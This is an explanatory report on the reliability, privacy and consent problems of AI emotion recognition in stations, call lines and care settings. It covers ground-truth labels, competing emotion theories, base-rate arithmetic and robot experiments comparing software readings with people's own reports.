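# AI emotion recognition where people cannot be interviewed afterwards: reliability, privacy and consent

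## How emotion recognition works and why it is used where people cannot be interviewed

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotional state to a person from their face, voice, body signals or words. It is part of a field called affective computing, and its proposed uses range from measuring customer satisfaction to noticing that a patient is in pain. The output is always an inference. The software receives what a person displays, such as a frown or a raised voice, and people then treat the result as a statement about what the person feels.

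The obvious way to check such an inference is a post-interaction interview, in which someone asks the person soon after an encounter what they felt and why. But organisations often want to use emotion recognition where nobody will hold that interview, including in stations and airports, on call lines, in chatbots with very many users, and in the care of people who cannot speak for themselves. Errors there can go unnoticed, and people may never learn that software had assessed their emotions. How much this matters depends first on how the software reaches its answer.

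### From a station barrier to a satisfaction figure

TechSpot reported that cameras in a Network Rail trial in Britain photographed people as they crossed a "virtual tripwire" and that the images were sent to Amazon's Rekognition service. Network Rail said in The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* that no analysis of emotions took place. Most systems that infer emotion from the face would process such images in much the same way.

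The software has to find a face before it can score it for emotion. Rekognition, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents to other organisations, draws a box around each possible face and returns a confidence from 0 to 100 that the box holds one, according to AWS's *FaceDetail*, a reference page for programmers. Detection works best on people who look straight at the camera. The software may miss turned or partly covered faces, or report them with lower confidence, according to AWS's *detect-faces* page. It may therefore miss a passenger looking down at her ticket and not score her emotions at all.

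*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open-source toolkit then measures the face. One network places landmarks, which are points around features such as the eyes and mouth (68 or 98 of them in the training images). Another network, first trained to recognise individual faces, condenses the face's overall appearance into a list of numbers. The toolkit combines the two sets of measurements and passes them to separate modules. One module estimates action units, the small facial movements into which psychologists divide expressions, such as the pull on the lip corners in a smile. Another estimates where the eyes are pointing. The emotion module picks one of eight labels: neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger or contempt. It relies on a statistical association between the measurements and the labels that people gave to earlier pictures, and uses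 neither the action units nor rules such as "lowered brows mean anger". The whole process takes 38 milliseconds a frame without a graphics card, or about 26 frames a second, fast enough for live video.

The system scores each emotion before it chooses a label. AWS's *Emotion* page lists happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm, fear and unknown, with confidences from 0 to 100. Suppose the passenger scores 62 for calm and 25 for sad. The operator must choose the threshold at which a reading counts. At 50, the system records her as calm, but at 80 she has no usable reading and is left out of the statistics. If the operator wants staff to approach anyone who might be upset and sets the threshold for sadness at 20, the same face triggers an alert.

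A satisfaction figure requires a further calculation, such as the share of happy or calm faces per hour. This assumes that a passenger's face shows what she feels and that the feeling is about the railway, when she may be reacting to a message from her sister. AWS rejects the first assumption in its documentation. It describes the output as a judgement of physical appearance and tells customers not to use it to determine anyone's internal emotional state, since a person who puts on a sad face may not be sad.

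### Voice, body signals and text

Emotion recognition on phone calls cannot use faces, but it can use both the sound of speech (pitch, loudness, pace) and the words. *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition* (2023) found that words contributed most to recognising satisfaction in call-centre conversations. This matters for privacy because a system that a company presents as analysing tone may depend mainly on what the caller said.

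Emotion recognition systems get body signals from wearables. For *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild*, Gao, Rahaman and colleagues (2021) gave wristbands to 23 school students for four weeks and recorded pulse, movement, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Conductance rises with emotional arousal, but also with mental effort and physical exertion, so a peak alone does not identify an emotion.

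Emotion recognition from text requires no sensor, because chat messages, emails and social media posts already exist as data. A language model can assign emotions to large numbers of them, including messages from conversations that ended years ago.

### What counts as the right answer

Whatever the input, developers need labels, which can be categorical or dimensional. A categorical label names an emotion from a fixed list. A dimensional label places the person on scales, usually valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Anger and sadness, for example, are both unpleasant but differ in arousal. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) used both kinds of label for a large collection of face images from the web. Its list of emotions had no place for bored, tired, confused or focused faces, so these were all categorised as "none", although annotators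 could still rate their valence and arousal. Such faces are probably common in a station queue.

The harder choice is the ground truth, the reference answer developers use to train and score a system. One option is to ask people to pose expressions and use the instruction as the label. Models do very well on such data, and Mollahosseini and colleagues cite 93.2 per cent accuracy on one laboratory collection. But posed expressions can differ in configuration, intensity and timing from spontaneous ones, such as those of passengers at a barrier.

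AffectNet relies on observers instead. The team queried three search engines with 1,250 emotion-related phrases in six languages, and twelve trained annotators labelled 450,000 of the resulting images, mostly with one annotator per image. On 36,000 images that two people labelled independently, they chose the same category 60.7 per cent of the time. OpenFace 3.0, which was trained partly on AffectNet, matches AffectNet's labels about 60 per cent of the time across eight emotions, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing among equally common categories. That is a real achievement, but it measures agreement with strangers looking at photographs, and nobody asked the people photographed what they felt. *End-to-End Continuous Speech Emotion Recognition in Real-life Customer Service Call Center Conversations* (2023) also relies on observers. Its annotators rated clients' satisfaction from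 recordings, so the ratings reflect how satisfied the clients sounded to outsiders.

The remaining option is self-report, a person's own statement by interview, questionnaire or rating scale. It dominates research with phones and wearables. *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (Gao, Ananthan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 such studies and found that 46 had used self-report as ground truth.

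A model that does well on one of these reference answers can fail on another because the answers describe different things. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested this with speech. They trained models on observers' labels for podcast clips, then ran them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own emotions straight after talking. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. It also penalises predictions that follow the right pattern but are too high or too low. For arousal, a speech model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of the monologues but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. For valence, a text model's score dropped from 0.64 to about 0.31.

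Better engineering would not have closed that gap, because the observers' labels were a poor match for the speakers' own answers. On the same monologues, agreement between observers and speakers was −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence, so a model that copied the observers perfectly would also have reproduced their errors.

The models did better on a set of acted conversations whose speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings. These speakers also agreed more closely with observers. El-Tawil and colleagues think the retrospective rating is the likely reason. If so, a test that shows people the footage before asking how they felt will overstate the system's accuracy. Valence was also much more predictable, with coefficients of up to 0.8, when speakers talked about something of great personal significance, and close to unpredictable in the monologues when little was at stake.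 This result is tentative because a language model estimated the significance and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings by hand. It still suggests that systems will predict valence poorly in routine encounters, where people mostly say things of little consequence to them.

People who read a written conversation can miss emotions that the writer felt, especially fear and relief. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 participants chatted with what they believed was a customer-service bot, though a hidden human operator wrote the replies. Participants later labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and outside annotators labelled it too. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, but agreed with the participants at only 0.21. In over 70 per cent of the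 cases where either side chose fear or relief, only the participant had chosen it. Both labels were rare, so the proportions are rough, but they would matter to a service that wants to find frightened customers. The annotators also labelled some self-reported annoyance as neutral.

Software can do this at least as well as people. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts that their writers had labelled with their own emotions, then compared the guesses of human annotators with those of five language models of the time. The models averaged an F1 score of 0.40, where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrongly added labels lower the score. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and annotators from other groups averaged 0.28. Even with the models' higher score, they would still mislabel the emotions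 of many writers.

### Where nobody asks

If people's own accounts differ this much from outside readings, the natural remedy is to collect more accounts. Organisations give several reasons for not doing so, some stronger than others.

Emotion recognition is proposed for public places because encounters there are short and crowds are large. A 2020 post from Griffith University made an early version of this argument for airports. It argued that surveys, interviews and feedback screens seemed "humanly impossible" at that scale and proposed facial analysis as automatic feedback instead. But an airport can learn how passengers feel without interviewing all of them. A random sample of 400 passengers, if they all answer, estimates a percentage to within about five points, whether the airport handles ten thousand people or ten million.

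Not all customers answer satisfaction surveys, which gives call lines and chat services their best argument for emotion recognition. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to score satisfaction from the transcript of every customer contact. The scores averaged 3.62 out of 5 for customers who answered the survey and 2.91 for the unsurveyed majority. On this evidence, surveys reach the more satisfied customers and overstate overall satisfaction. But the researchers could compare the model's scores with customers' own ratings only for people who had given one (the correlation was about 0.65), so they could not check the scores for the unsurveyed majority. The direction of the gap is still plausible, since a review of sensing studies by Gao and colleagues cites earlier work in which patients who ignored satisfaction surveys were less likely to be satisfied than those who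 replied.

Cost is becoming a weaker reason not to interview people, because AI can conduct interviews on a scale that no human staff could manage. But it can still fail to get a completed survey from most of the people it calls. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer phoned 104 adults; 70 picked up and 30 finished the survey.

Someone who is driving, or taking an object from a robot's hand, cannot stop to fill in a rating scale, and asking them during the task would change the experience being recorded. They can only be interviewed later, and *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) acknowledges that, in its robot experiment, asking participants after the handover may have let them rationalise their first reaction.

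Some people cannot be interviewed whatever the budget or timing, such as infants, unconscious patients and many people with advanced dementia. Carers and clinicians have to judge what these people feel from what they can observe, with or without software, and their judgement becomes the ground truth because nothing else is available.

### What an interview can and cannot do

Interviews are also an imperfect way to learn what someone felt. Details of an experience fade quickly, and people fill the gaps with reconstructions that suit their present beliefs or mood, often without noticing. The usual advice is therefore to ask as soon as possible, but Dudzik and Broekens (2023), in *A Valid Self-Report is Never Late, Nor is it Early*, argue that one can also ask too soon. According to the psychological theories they draw on, an emotion develops as a person works out what an event means for their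 goals and values, and a question in the first moments comes before that process is finished. A passenger whose train has just been cancelled may report surprise at first, and anger only once she has worked out what she will miss. They conclude that there is a best time to ask about each kind of event, but say that nobody yet knows when it is.

Even when a question is well timed, people may say what they think sounds acceptable, agree with whatever the question suggests, or settle on the middle of the scale. Gao and colleagues list these biases and found that researchers rarely do much to trace them. Only three of the 49 studies reported a response rate. In the school study with wristbands, students differed consistently in how confident they were in their answers. Two students in one class showed very similar skin-conductance patterns but rated their engagement at 4.2 and 3.2 out of 5. Gao,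 Rahaman and colleagues take such mismatches as a warning against trusting self-report alone. The mismatches are equally a reason for caution about skin conductance, because the comparison cannot show which measure was wrong.

These faults damage the interview as a measurement but do much less harm to its other uses. If an interviewer tells the passenger at the barrier that the software scored her as sad, she can reply that she was squinting into the sun, which more footage would not explain as directly. She also learns, perhaps for the first time, that software read her face, and she can object and ask what will happen to the record. An ordinary satisfaction survey does none of this unless the interviewer mentions the reading, and even a frank conversation happens after the software has read her face.

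Interviewing a sample of passengers preserves only some of the benefits of interviewing everyone. Interviews with a few hundred passengers might well reveal that the system misclassifies squinting as sadness, and the operator could then correct the error for everyone. But passengers outside the sample would still not know that the system had analyzed their expressions, so they would have had no chance to object.

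## What theory and arithmetic say about reading emotions without asking

An operator who cannot interview every passenger might still trust the software for one of two reasons. Emotions might show so reliably on the face that asking adds little. Or the software might misclassify many individuals and still be accurate about the crowd, because its errors cancel out. Whether the first reason holds depends on how emotions work, while the second depends mostly on arithmetic.

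### Three theories of what a face shows

Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made influential, holds that people have a small number of emotions that evolved to handle basic life situations, each with its own recurring pattern of behaviour. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* describes this as a kind of "one-to-one" correspondence between emotion and behaviour. The typical angry face, for instance, has furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. Under this theory, software that detected this face, or a typical angry voice, would be detecting good evidence of anger.

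Few scientists now think that every angry person makes the same face. Supporters of basic emotion theory attribute the exceptions to influences outside the emotion itself. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists several, including cultural accents, rules about what people may show in company, and attempts to control a feeling. Such rules surely apply on a railway platform full of strangers, so even if the theory is right, a distressed commuter may show nothing a camera could use.

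In appraisal theories, an emotion develops as a person evaluates an event. In one version, Klaus Scherer's Component Process Model, each step of the evaluation moves particular facial muscles. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* gives the model's predictions for fear. Suppose a stranger suddenly runs at a passenger. The suddenness should raise her brows and upper eyelids and open her mouth, among other movements. When she realises he threatens what she wants, her brows should lower and her eyelids and lips tighten. If she then decides she can do little about it, her brows should rise again and her lips stretch and part.

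Together, these predictions include 14 action units that could occur in fear, though not all of them have to appear. A lowered brow is ambiguous by itself because the model links it to suddenness, unpleasantness, obstruction and a sense of power. If the model is right, a camera might detect that something is going badly for the passenger, but it would need the sequence of movements to distinguish fear from anger.

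Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is the least encouraging for systems that analyze only faces. In this theory, "anger" names a varied group of experiences that the brain constructs from the state of the body, the situation and learned concepts. An angry person may scowl, smile or sit still, depending on what serves her at the time. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* uses a close-up of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The full photograph shows Serena Williams celebrating after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. By the same reasoning, a raised voice on a phone call could mean anger, delight or a bad connection.

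### What the 2019 review found

The theories disagree about why facial expressions vary, but an operator mainly needs to know how much they vary. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tried to answer that question in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* without choosing between the theories. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Child Emotion Lab's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019).

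The review applies four tests to a claim such as "a scowl means anger". Reliability, or sensitivity, is how often angry people scowl. Specificity is high if people rarely scowl when they are not angry. Generalisability requires the same results across studies, situations and populations. Validity requires evidence that the people in the study really were angry. For reliability and specificity, it counts rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong support, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak.

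The main figures on reliability come from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People showed the predicted facial expression in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31. Both results count as weak, although they show that the predicted expressions carry some information.

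Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies did not report how often people made an expression without feeling the emotion it is supposed to signal. This gap matters more to an operator than the weak reliability, as the arithmetic below shows. Generalisability is also poorly established. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies.

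Older research looks more favourable because much of it asked observers about posed photographs. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) separates three questions that such research conflates: what faces people produce, how accurately observers infer the emotion behind them, and how observers respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. A posed photograph cannot answer the second question if the person posing felt no particular emotion.

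Offering observers a short list of emotions also inflates their agreement. People who must choose from six words usually call a scowl angry, but they readily choose "determined" or "puzzled" when researchers add those options. In a study without a list, Hadza participants in Tanzania called scowling faces angry 65 per cent of the time, which is moderate reliability. They also often called frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces angry, so the word was not specific to scowls.

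Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. Their figures concern faces that researchers had specified in advance. A trained system can use any cue in its data, including ones that no theory has proposed, so these figures do not set an upper limit on software's accuracy.

### The reply from larger datasets

In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos chosen to stir emotions. Viewers chose what they felt from a list of 34 emotions and rated the intensity of each one they chose. Human raters and a neural network scored the viewers' faces, and the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the reported emotions from those scores.

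Predictions from a single person's recording correlated with the average viewer's report for that video at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged across viewers and adjusted for the limited number of them, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively. The lead author works at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion AI.

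The two camps are closer on individuals than their dispute suggests. Cowen and colleagues say that their modest result for individuals agrees with recent meta-analyses of how well faces match feelings across the six best-studied emotions. They also reject the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of an emotional state. They differ from Barrett mainly in arguing that faces have similar meanings across cultures and that people express many more than six emotions.

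Neither claim helps an operator much. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found 28 dimensions of facial expression whose meanings were 63 per cent preserved across six countries, but its participants were interpreting expressions they had mimicked. The number of emotions is also in dispute. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* reports a suspicion, shared by Barrett, that the statistical method in an earlier study of the same videos favoured the categories its designers had started with. Even the 2024 results put sadness and anger on one dimension of facial expression, and joy and relief on another. A camera that cannot separate sadness from anger may still detect that a passenger is unhappy, but staff would not know whether to expect sadness or anger.

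Some computer-vision researchers have given up single labels because of such overlaps. In *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026) compare using a single label to calling a cyan object either green or blue, and they describe each face as a mixture of emotions instead. A mixture describes a display better, but they checked theirs by asking other people what they saw in the pictures, so it still reflects onlookers' judgments.

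The high correlations for averages are the best evidence for reading a crowd's emotions, but they come from groups whose members had all watched the same clip. Passengers who cross a barrier in the same hour have had different experiences that day. A correlation is also unaffected by any constant error. If software overstated distress by nine percentage points at every station, its figures would still correlate perfectly with the true levels.

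### Whether people's own answers deserve the last word

All these results are judged against self-report, despite the problems with memory and timing described earlier. Barrett and colleagues add that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and that people with alexithymia cannot put their feelings into words. If another measure did better, interviews would no longer be the standard.

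In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave a vision language model, which takes video and answers in text, sets of three emotional videos and asked it millions of times which was the odd one out. They used the answers to map how the videos relate to one another emotionally. This map matched the brain activity of five people watching the videos better than maps built from human ratings did. But the ratings came from an earlier study, not from the five people in the scanner, and the researchers simulated the human odd-one-out choices from those ratings. The maps also describe videos rather than individual viewers, so the comparison cannot show that any particular viewer was wrong about what she felt.

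A more general problem with overruling people by measurement is that researchers must know who was afraid before they can learn which brain activity or skin response goes with fear. In most studies they either ask the participants or assume that the stimulus had the intended effect. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measure that identifies an emotion consistently across studies; in anger, skin conductance can go up, go down or stay the same. A sensor reading may be a reason to doubt a particular answer, as when an employee tells his manager that he is fine, but sensors cannot replace self-report in general, because researchers need self-report to interpret the readings.

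In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) makes the stronger claim that the person who has an emotion has the final say over its meaning. Inoshita defines that meaning as the spread of labels that a population of annotators would assign. Some of the spread comes from having too few annotators, and some would remain however many there were. With realistic numbers of annotators, nobody can estimate the remaining part well for a single case, so a system's high confidence is not evidence that it has. Inoshita adds the moral premise that people should not treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover.

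The statistical half of this argument concerns disagreement among onlookers, which is different from uncertainty about what the person feels, so it gives no reason to favour her account. The moral premise does so only if she has better access than the system to what gives the emotion its meaning. Inoshita says she does, because she knows the context. This is convincing when the question is why a passenger is upset, but less so when the person is confused or in denial. It is a good argument for a right to contradict the software, but a weaker one for scoring every answer she gives as correct.

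### One system and 10,000 people

Suppose, for now, that an interview can establish who is distressed. A system assesses 10,000 people, of whom 200 (2 per cent) are distressed. Its sensitivity is 80 per cent, so it flags 160 of the distressed people. Its specificity is 90 per cent, so it also flags 980 of the 9,800 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
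| Not distressed | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged people are distressed, a positive predictive value of 14 per cent. Staff who approached everyone the system flagged would be wrong roughly six times out of seven, and would still miss 40 people who might have needed help.

The positive predictive value is low because the base rate is low. People who are not distressed outnumber those who are by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are distressed people to find. On a hospital ward where 20 per cent of patients were distressed, the same system would have a positive predictive value of 67 per cent. The low base rate is also why the missing figures on specificity matter so much. If a facial sign appeared in only 22 per cent of distressed people and 1 per cent of everyone else, 31 per cent of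 those who showed it at the station would be distressed. If it appeared in 10 per cent of everyone else, the figure would be about 4 per cent.

Positive predictive value, the probability that a scowling person is angry, is easily confused with sensitivity. A diagram in the review by Barrett and colleagues describes it as the probability that an angry person is scowling, which is the sensitivity. An operator needs the positive predictive value. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The system in the example classifies 89.8 per cent of people correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 98 per cent correctly.

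A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more distressed people. If it raised specificity to 99 per cent and lowered sensitivity to 50 per cent, about half the flagged people would be distressed, but the system would miss 100 of the 200 distressed people.

### Why averages do not escape the problem

An operator that only wants to know how many passengers are distressed, not which ones, would still get a large overestimate from counting flags. The system flags 11.4 per cent of passengers, nearly six times the true figure. Reading more passengers does not correct this, because false alarms add to the total and misses at this base rate are far too few to offset them.

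If the operator knows the error rates, it can correct the figure. The flagged share consists of distressed people whom the system catches and other people whom it flags by mistake:

flagged share = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the base rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

base rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

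In the example this is (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.014 / 0.70, which gives the correct 2 per cent. The result depends heavily on the specificity. An operator who assumed a specificity of 95 per cent would calculate 8.5 per cent, more than four times the true figure, and one who assumed 85 per cent would get minus 5.5 per cent, which is obviously wrong. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less here. Assuming a sensitivity of 70 per cent would give 2.3 per cent.

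Tracking changes over time avoids some of this, since a constant error cancels out in a comparison between Monday and Tuesday. But if distress doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, the flagged share would rise only from 11.4 to 12.8 per cent. A fall in specificity from 90 to about 88.6 per cent would produce the same rise with no change in distress, and could conceivably happen if low winter sun made more passengers squint.

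### How many people someone must ask

The operator cannot work out sensitivity and specificity from the readings alone, because many combinations of base rate and error rates produce a flagged share of 11.4 per cent. More cameras would only measure that share more precisely. Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires finding out how a sample of people actually felt.

Sensitivity takes the most interviews to measure, because only distressed people can be used to estimate it. Estimating a proportion p within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² people. For a sensitivity near 80 per cent and a margin of 10 points, that is 62 distressed people. At a base rate of 2 per cent, finding them takes about 3,100 completed interviews with randomly chosen passengers. A margin of five points would take about 12,300. An operator that cannot estimate the sensitivity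 beforehand should plan for the worst case, 50 per cent, which requires about 4,800 interviews for the 10-point margin.

These 3,100 random interviews would already answer the group question, because the operator could use them to estimate the share of distressed passengers directly, as 2 per cent give or take half a point. If the operator used them only to measure specificity and then applied the correction, the uncertainty about specificity alone would leave a range from about 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. For a single snapshot, the software therefore adds almost nothing to the interviews needed to validate it. It could be useful afterwards, on days without interviews, provided its error rates stayed the same.

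With targeted sampling, the operator needs to interview only about 185 flagged people to estimate the positive predictive value within five points. But the operator cannot estimate sensitivity from those interviews, because everyone the system missed is among the unflagged, only about one in 220 of whom is distressed. Even dividing interviews between flagged and unflagged people in the best way reduces the 3,100 needed by only about 5 per cent.

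Other information would narrow the search further. The operator could interview a larger share of the unflagged people whose scores fell just below the threshold, and weight the results to correct for this. It could also start with people who had asked staff for help, but they may be more visibly upset than other distressed passengers and so easier for the system to detect. Measuring sensitivity on them would probably overestimate sensitivity across all distressed passengers.

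Refusals add to the work and can bias the answer. At the completion rate of the AI telephone survey mentioned earlier, 3,100 interviews would take more than 10,700 calls, assuming distressed people are as willing to talk as anyone else. If 60 per cent of other passengers agreed but only 30 per cent of distressed ones did, staff would have to approach about 10,300 people to find their 62. The bias depends on which distressed people refuse or conceal how they feel. If those in tears refuse, the sample loses cases the system caught, and the system's sensitivity looks too low. If people who hide their distress from the camera also hide it from the interviewer, the system's misses go uncounted and its sensitivity looks too high. For example, if half of the 40 missed passengers said they felt fine, the measured sensitivity would be 89 per cent.

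Developers of these systems can fairly complain that honest mistakes in the interviews also make their software look less accurate than it is. Suppose the interview identifies 90 per cent of distressed people and wrongly classes 1 per cent of the others as distressed. Among 10,000 passengers, 200 of them distressed, it would record 278 as distressed, 98 of them wrongly. If the interview's errors were unrelated to the software's, a system with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent would appear to have a sensitivity of 55 per cent. A short questionnaire is therefore a poor reference for a rare state, and anyone who reports distress should get a fuller conversation before the operator counts the case.

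The interviewer should not know the system's reading until the passenger has answered, since it could influence her questions and how she interprets the replies. She can reveal it afterwards. The operator also has to keep each reading linked to an identifiable passenger until the interview is over, so validation requires more personal data than an anonymous count.

### Whether the rates hold at another site

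If an operator validates the system at one station, the positive predictive value will hold at its other stations only if the base rate is the same there, as the hospital ward shows. In the formula, sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the base rate, but in practice they depend on who the people are and what is happening to them. Quiet worry on a platform may be much harder to detect than open panic after an accident, even if interviewers would record both as distress. Accuracy can also differ between emotions, so an overall score does not show how well the system detects a particular one. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* summarises research on tutoring software in which face readings agreed with self-report 84 per cent of the time for happiness and 7 per cent for surprise.

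Cowen and colleagues show that a model trained in one country can fail badly in another. Their model trained on Japanese participants predicted average reports in Japan with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.01 for a model trained on Americans. Most of the difference arose because the Japanese participants moved their faces less. After the researchers rescaled the expressions within each country, the American model's correlation rose to 0.67. This improvement is encouraging, but it required recordings from Japan, and the comparison also used Japanese participants' own reports to align the emotion words of the two languages. Only 61 people took the Japanese survey, so the exact figures may not hold for the country as a whole.

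A new site therefore needs its own interviews, though a modest number can reveal some failures. By interviewing 200 randomly chosen passengers, the operator could distinguish a specificity of 80 per cent from the 90 per cent it expected. But the sample would include only about four distressed people, too few to estimate how many the system misses.

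## Experiments that compare the system's reading with what people say they felt

Laboratory experiments involve far fewer people than the thousands a station operator would need to interview, but researchers know whom the software assessed and can ask those people minutes later what they felt. Several recent experiments involving robots and automated cars have done this. The participants had agreed to take part and usually sat or stood near a camera, so their emotions were mostly easier to assess than they would be on a crowded platform.

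### Faces and words in the same conversation

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading the same people's emotions. Twenty adults aged 22 to 90 each had two spoken conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot. A neural network called SilNet labelled their facial expressions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 analysed what they said. After each conversation, participants used a chart of valence and arousal to report the emotion they had felt, giving 40 self-reports in total.

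The face network did badly. It chose disgust 14 times and anger 11 times, although participants mostly reported happiness, calmness or attention. Participants reported attention in eight conversations, and the network labelled five of these as disgust. It could not have labelled any of the eight correctly, because attention was not one of its labels.

Dragut and colleagues left out such cases when they calculated the network's accuracy. It matched 23.8 per cent of the remaining self-reports, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from random guessing among six emotions. Judging from the published counts, that was five matches out of 21, when guessing would average three or four, so the result is hard to distinguish from chance.

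The text analysis agreed with 45 per cent of self-reports across all 40 conversations. Judging from the counts, the text analysis agreed with about 15 of the 21 self-reports that the face network could have got right, or 71 per cent. The text analysis therefore had a larger advantage over the face network than it appears from the published figures.

Even so, the text analysis was not very informative. Participants reported happiness in 14 of those 21 conversations, so a system that always answered "happy" would have scored 67 per cent. The text analysis recognised 12 of the 14 happy conversations, but only two of the nine calm ones and one of the eight attentive ones. The researchers had also told the same language model which emotion to evoke, and in all 20 second conversations this was happiness. If that instruction was still in the model's input when it analysed the conversation, the model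 had a clue that no call-line operator could provide.

The researchers attribute the network's errors to a "poker face", the furrowed brows of people concentrating on talking to a machine, which the software misclassified as hostility. The text analysis tended to classify participants' present state as negative when they described an old fright that they now found funny. A caller who calmly describes last week's panic could trigger the same error.

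Human readers can also see emotions that the writer does not report. In the customer-service chats that Labat and colleagues studied, annotators sometimes saw desire in messages that participants had labelled neutral. Of all the messages that annotators labelled desire or participants labelled neutral, 15 per cent had both labels.

Dragut and colleagues recommend that the robot ask a person how they are finding the conversation when their face is serious but their words are cheerful. A robot or chatbot could easily ask this, but a camera above a ticket barrier could not.

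### What observers see and what people report

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* reports two experiments from Monash University with vision language models. In the first, the researchers chose 36 clips of people making a wooden bird feeder while a robot brought them objects. Sixty online annotators described in their own words the emotions people were expressing, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described the same clips. In the second, 40 people assembled bags of sweets with a different robot, which the researchers made stop too far away during some deliveries. Gemini described the participants' reactions from video, and the participants wrote down what they were feeling.

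The researchers needed a way to compare free-text descriptions. They used an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The top line of the formula multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Gemini's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to the annotators' descriptions in the first experiment and 0.693 to the participants' own descriptions in the second.

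These scores are not percentages of correct answers. In the first experiment, a much cruder system scored 0.771 by combining a face classifier's label with a list of detected objects, giving output such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". Two texts can evidently score well because they describe the same kind of scene. When the researchers restricted Gemini to a single emotion word, it scored 0.808 and the older face classifier scored 0.799, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of Gemini's advantage therefore came from describing the scene and writing in sentences.

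A separate measure scored how positive the wording was on a scale from −1 to 1. Gemini's descriptions differed from the annotators' by an average of 0.58, and the cruder system's by −0.43. Gemini's average difference was larger, although the researchers take its positive sign as evidence that it was better aligned with the annotators. If Gemini describes people as more content than they look, that would be a serious fault in a system meant to notice distress.

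The drop from 0.860 to 0.693 would be expected if people's feelings differ from their appearance, but the two experiments also used different people, robots and tasks. The annotators wrote about someone else's expression, while the participants wrote about their own feelings, and this difference in wording could lower the similarity even when both described the same emotion. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking annotators to describe the clips from the second experiment. They also report no score for a crude system in that experiment, so it is unclear how much lower than 0.693 a description of the scene with the wrong emotion would score.

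The second experiment also tested whether people liked a robot that responded to their apparent emotions. After one failed delivery, the robot gave a fixed apology. After another, it used Gemini's description to adapt the apology, in one case by complimenting a participant's laugh. In the exit interview, 31 of the 40 participants preferred the adapted apology.

This preference is poor evidence that the robot understood participants. Gemini's descriptions matched participants' own about equally well whether they preferred the adapted apology (0.697) or not (0.678). Most people without experience of service robots found the apology sincere even when the robot had misread them. The interviewer also asked participants whether they preferred the "emotion-aware" apology, and that label may have encouraged them to choose it. Trust in the robot fell after a failed delivery whichever apology it gave.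 A company that judged its emotion recognition by customers' approval could therefore miss many wrong readings.

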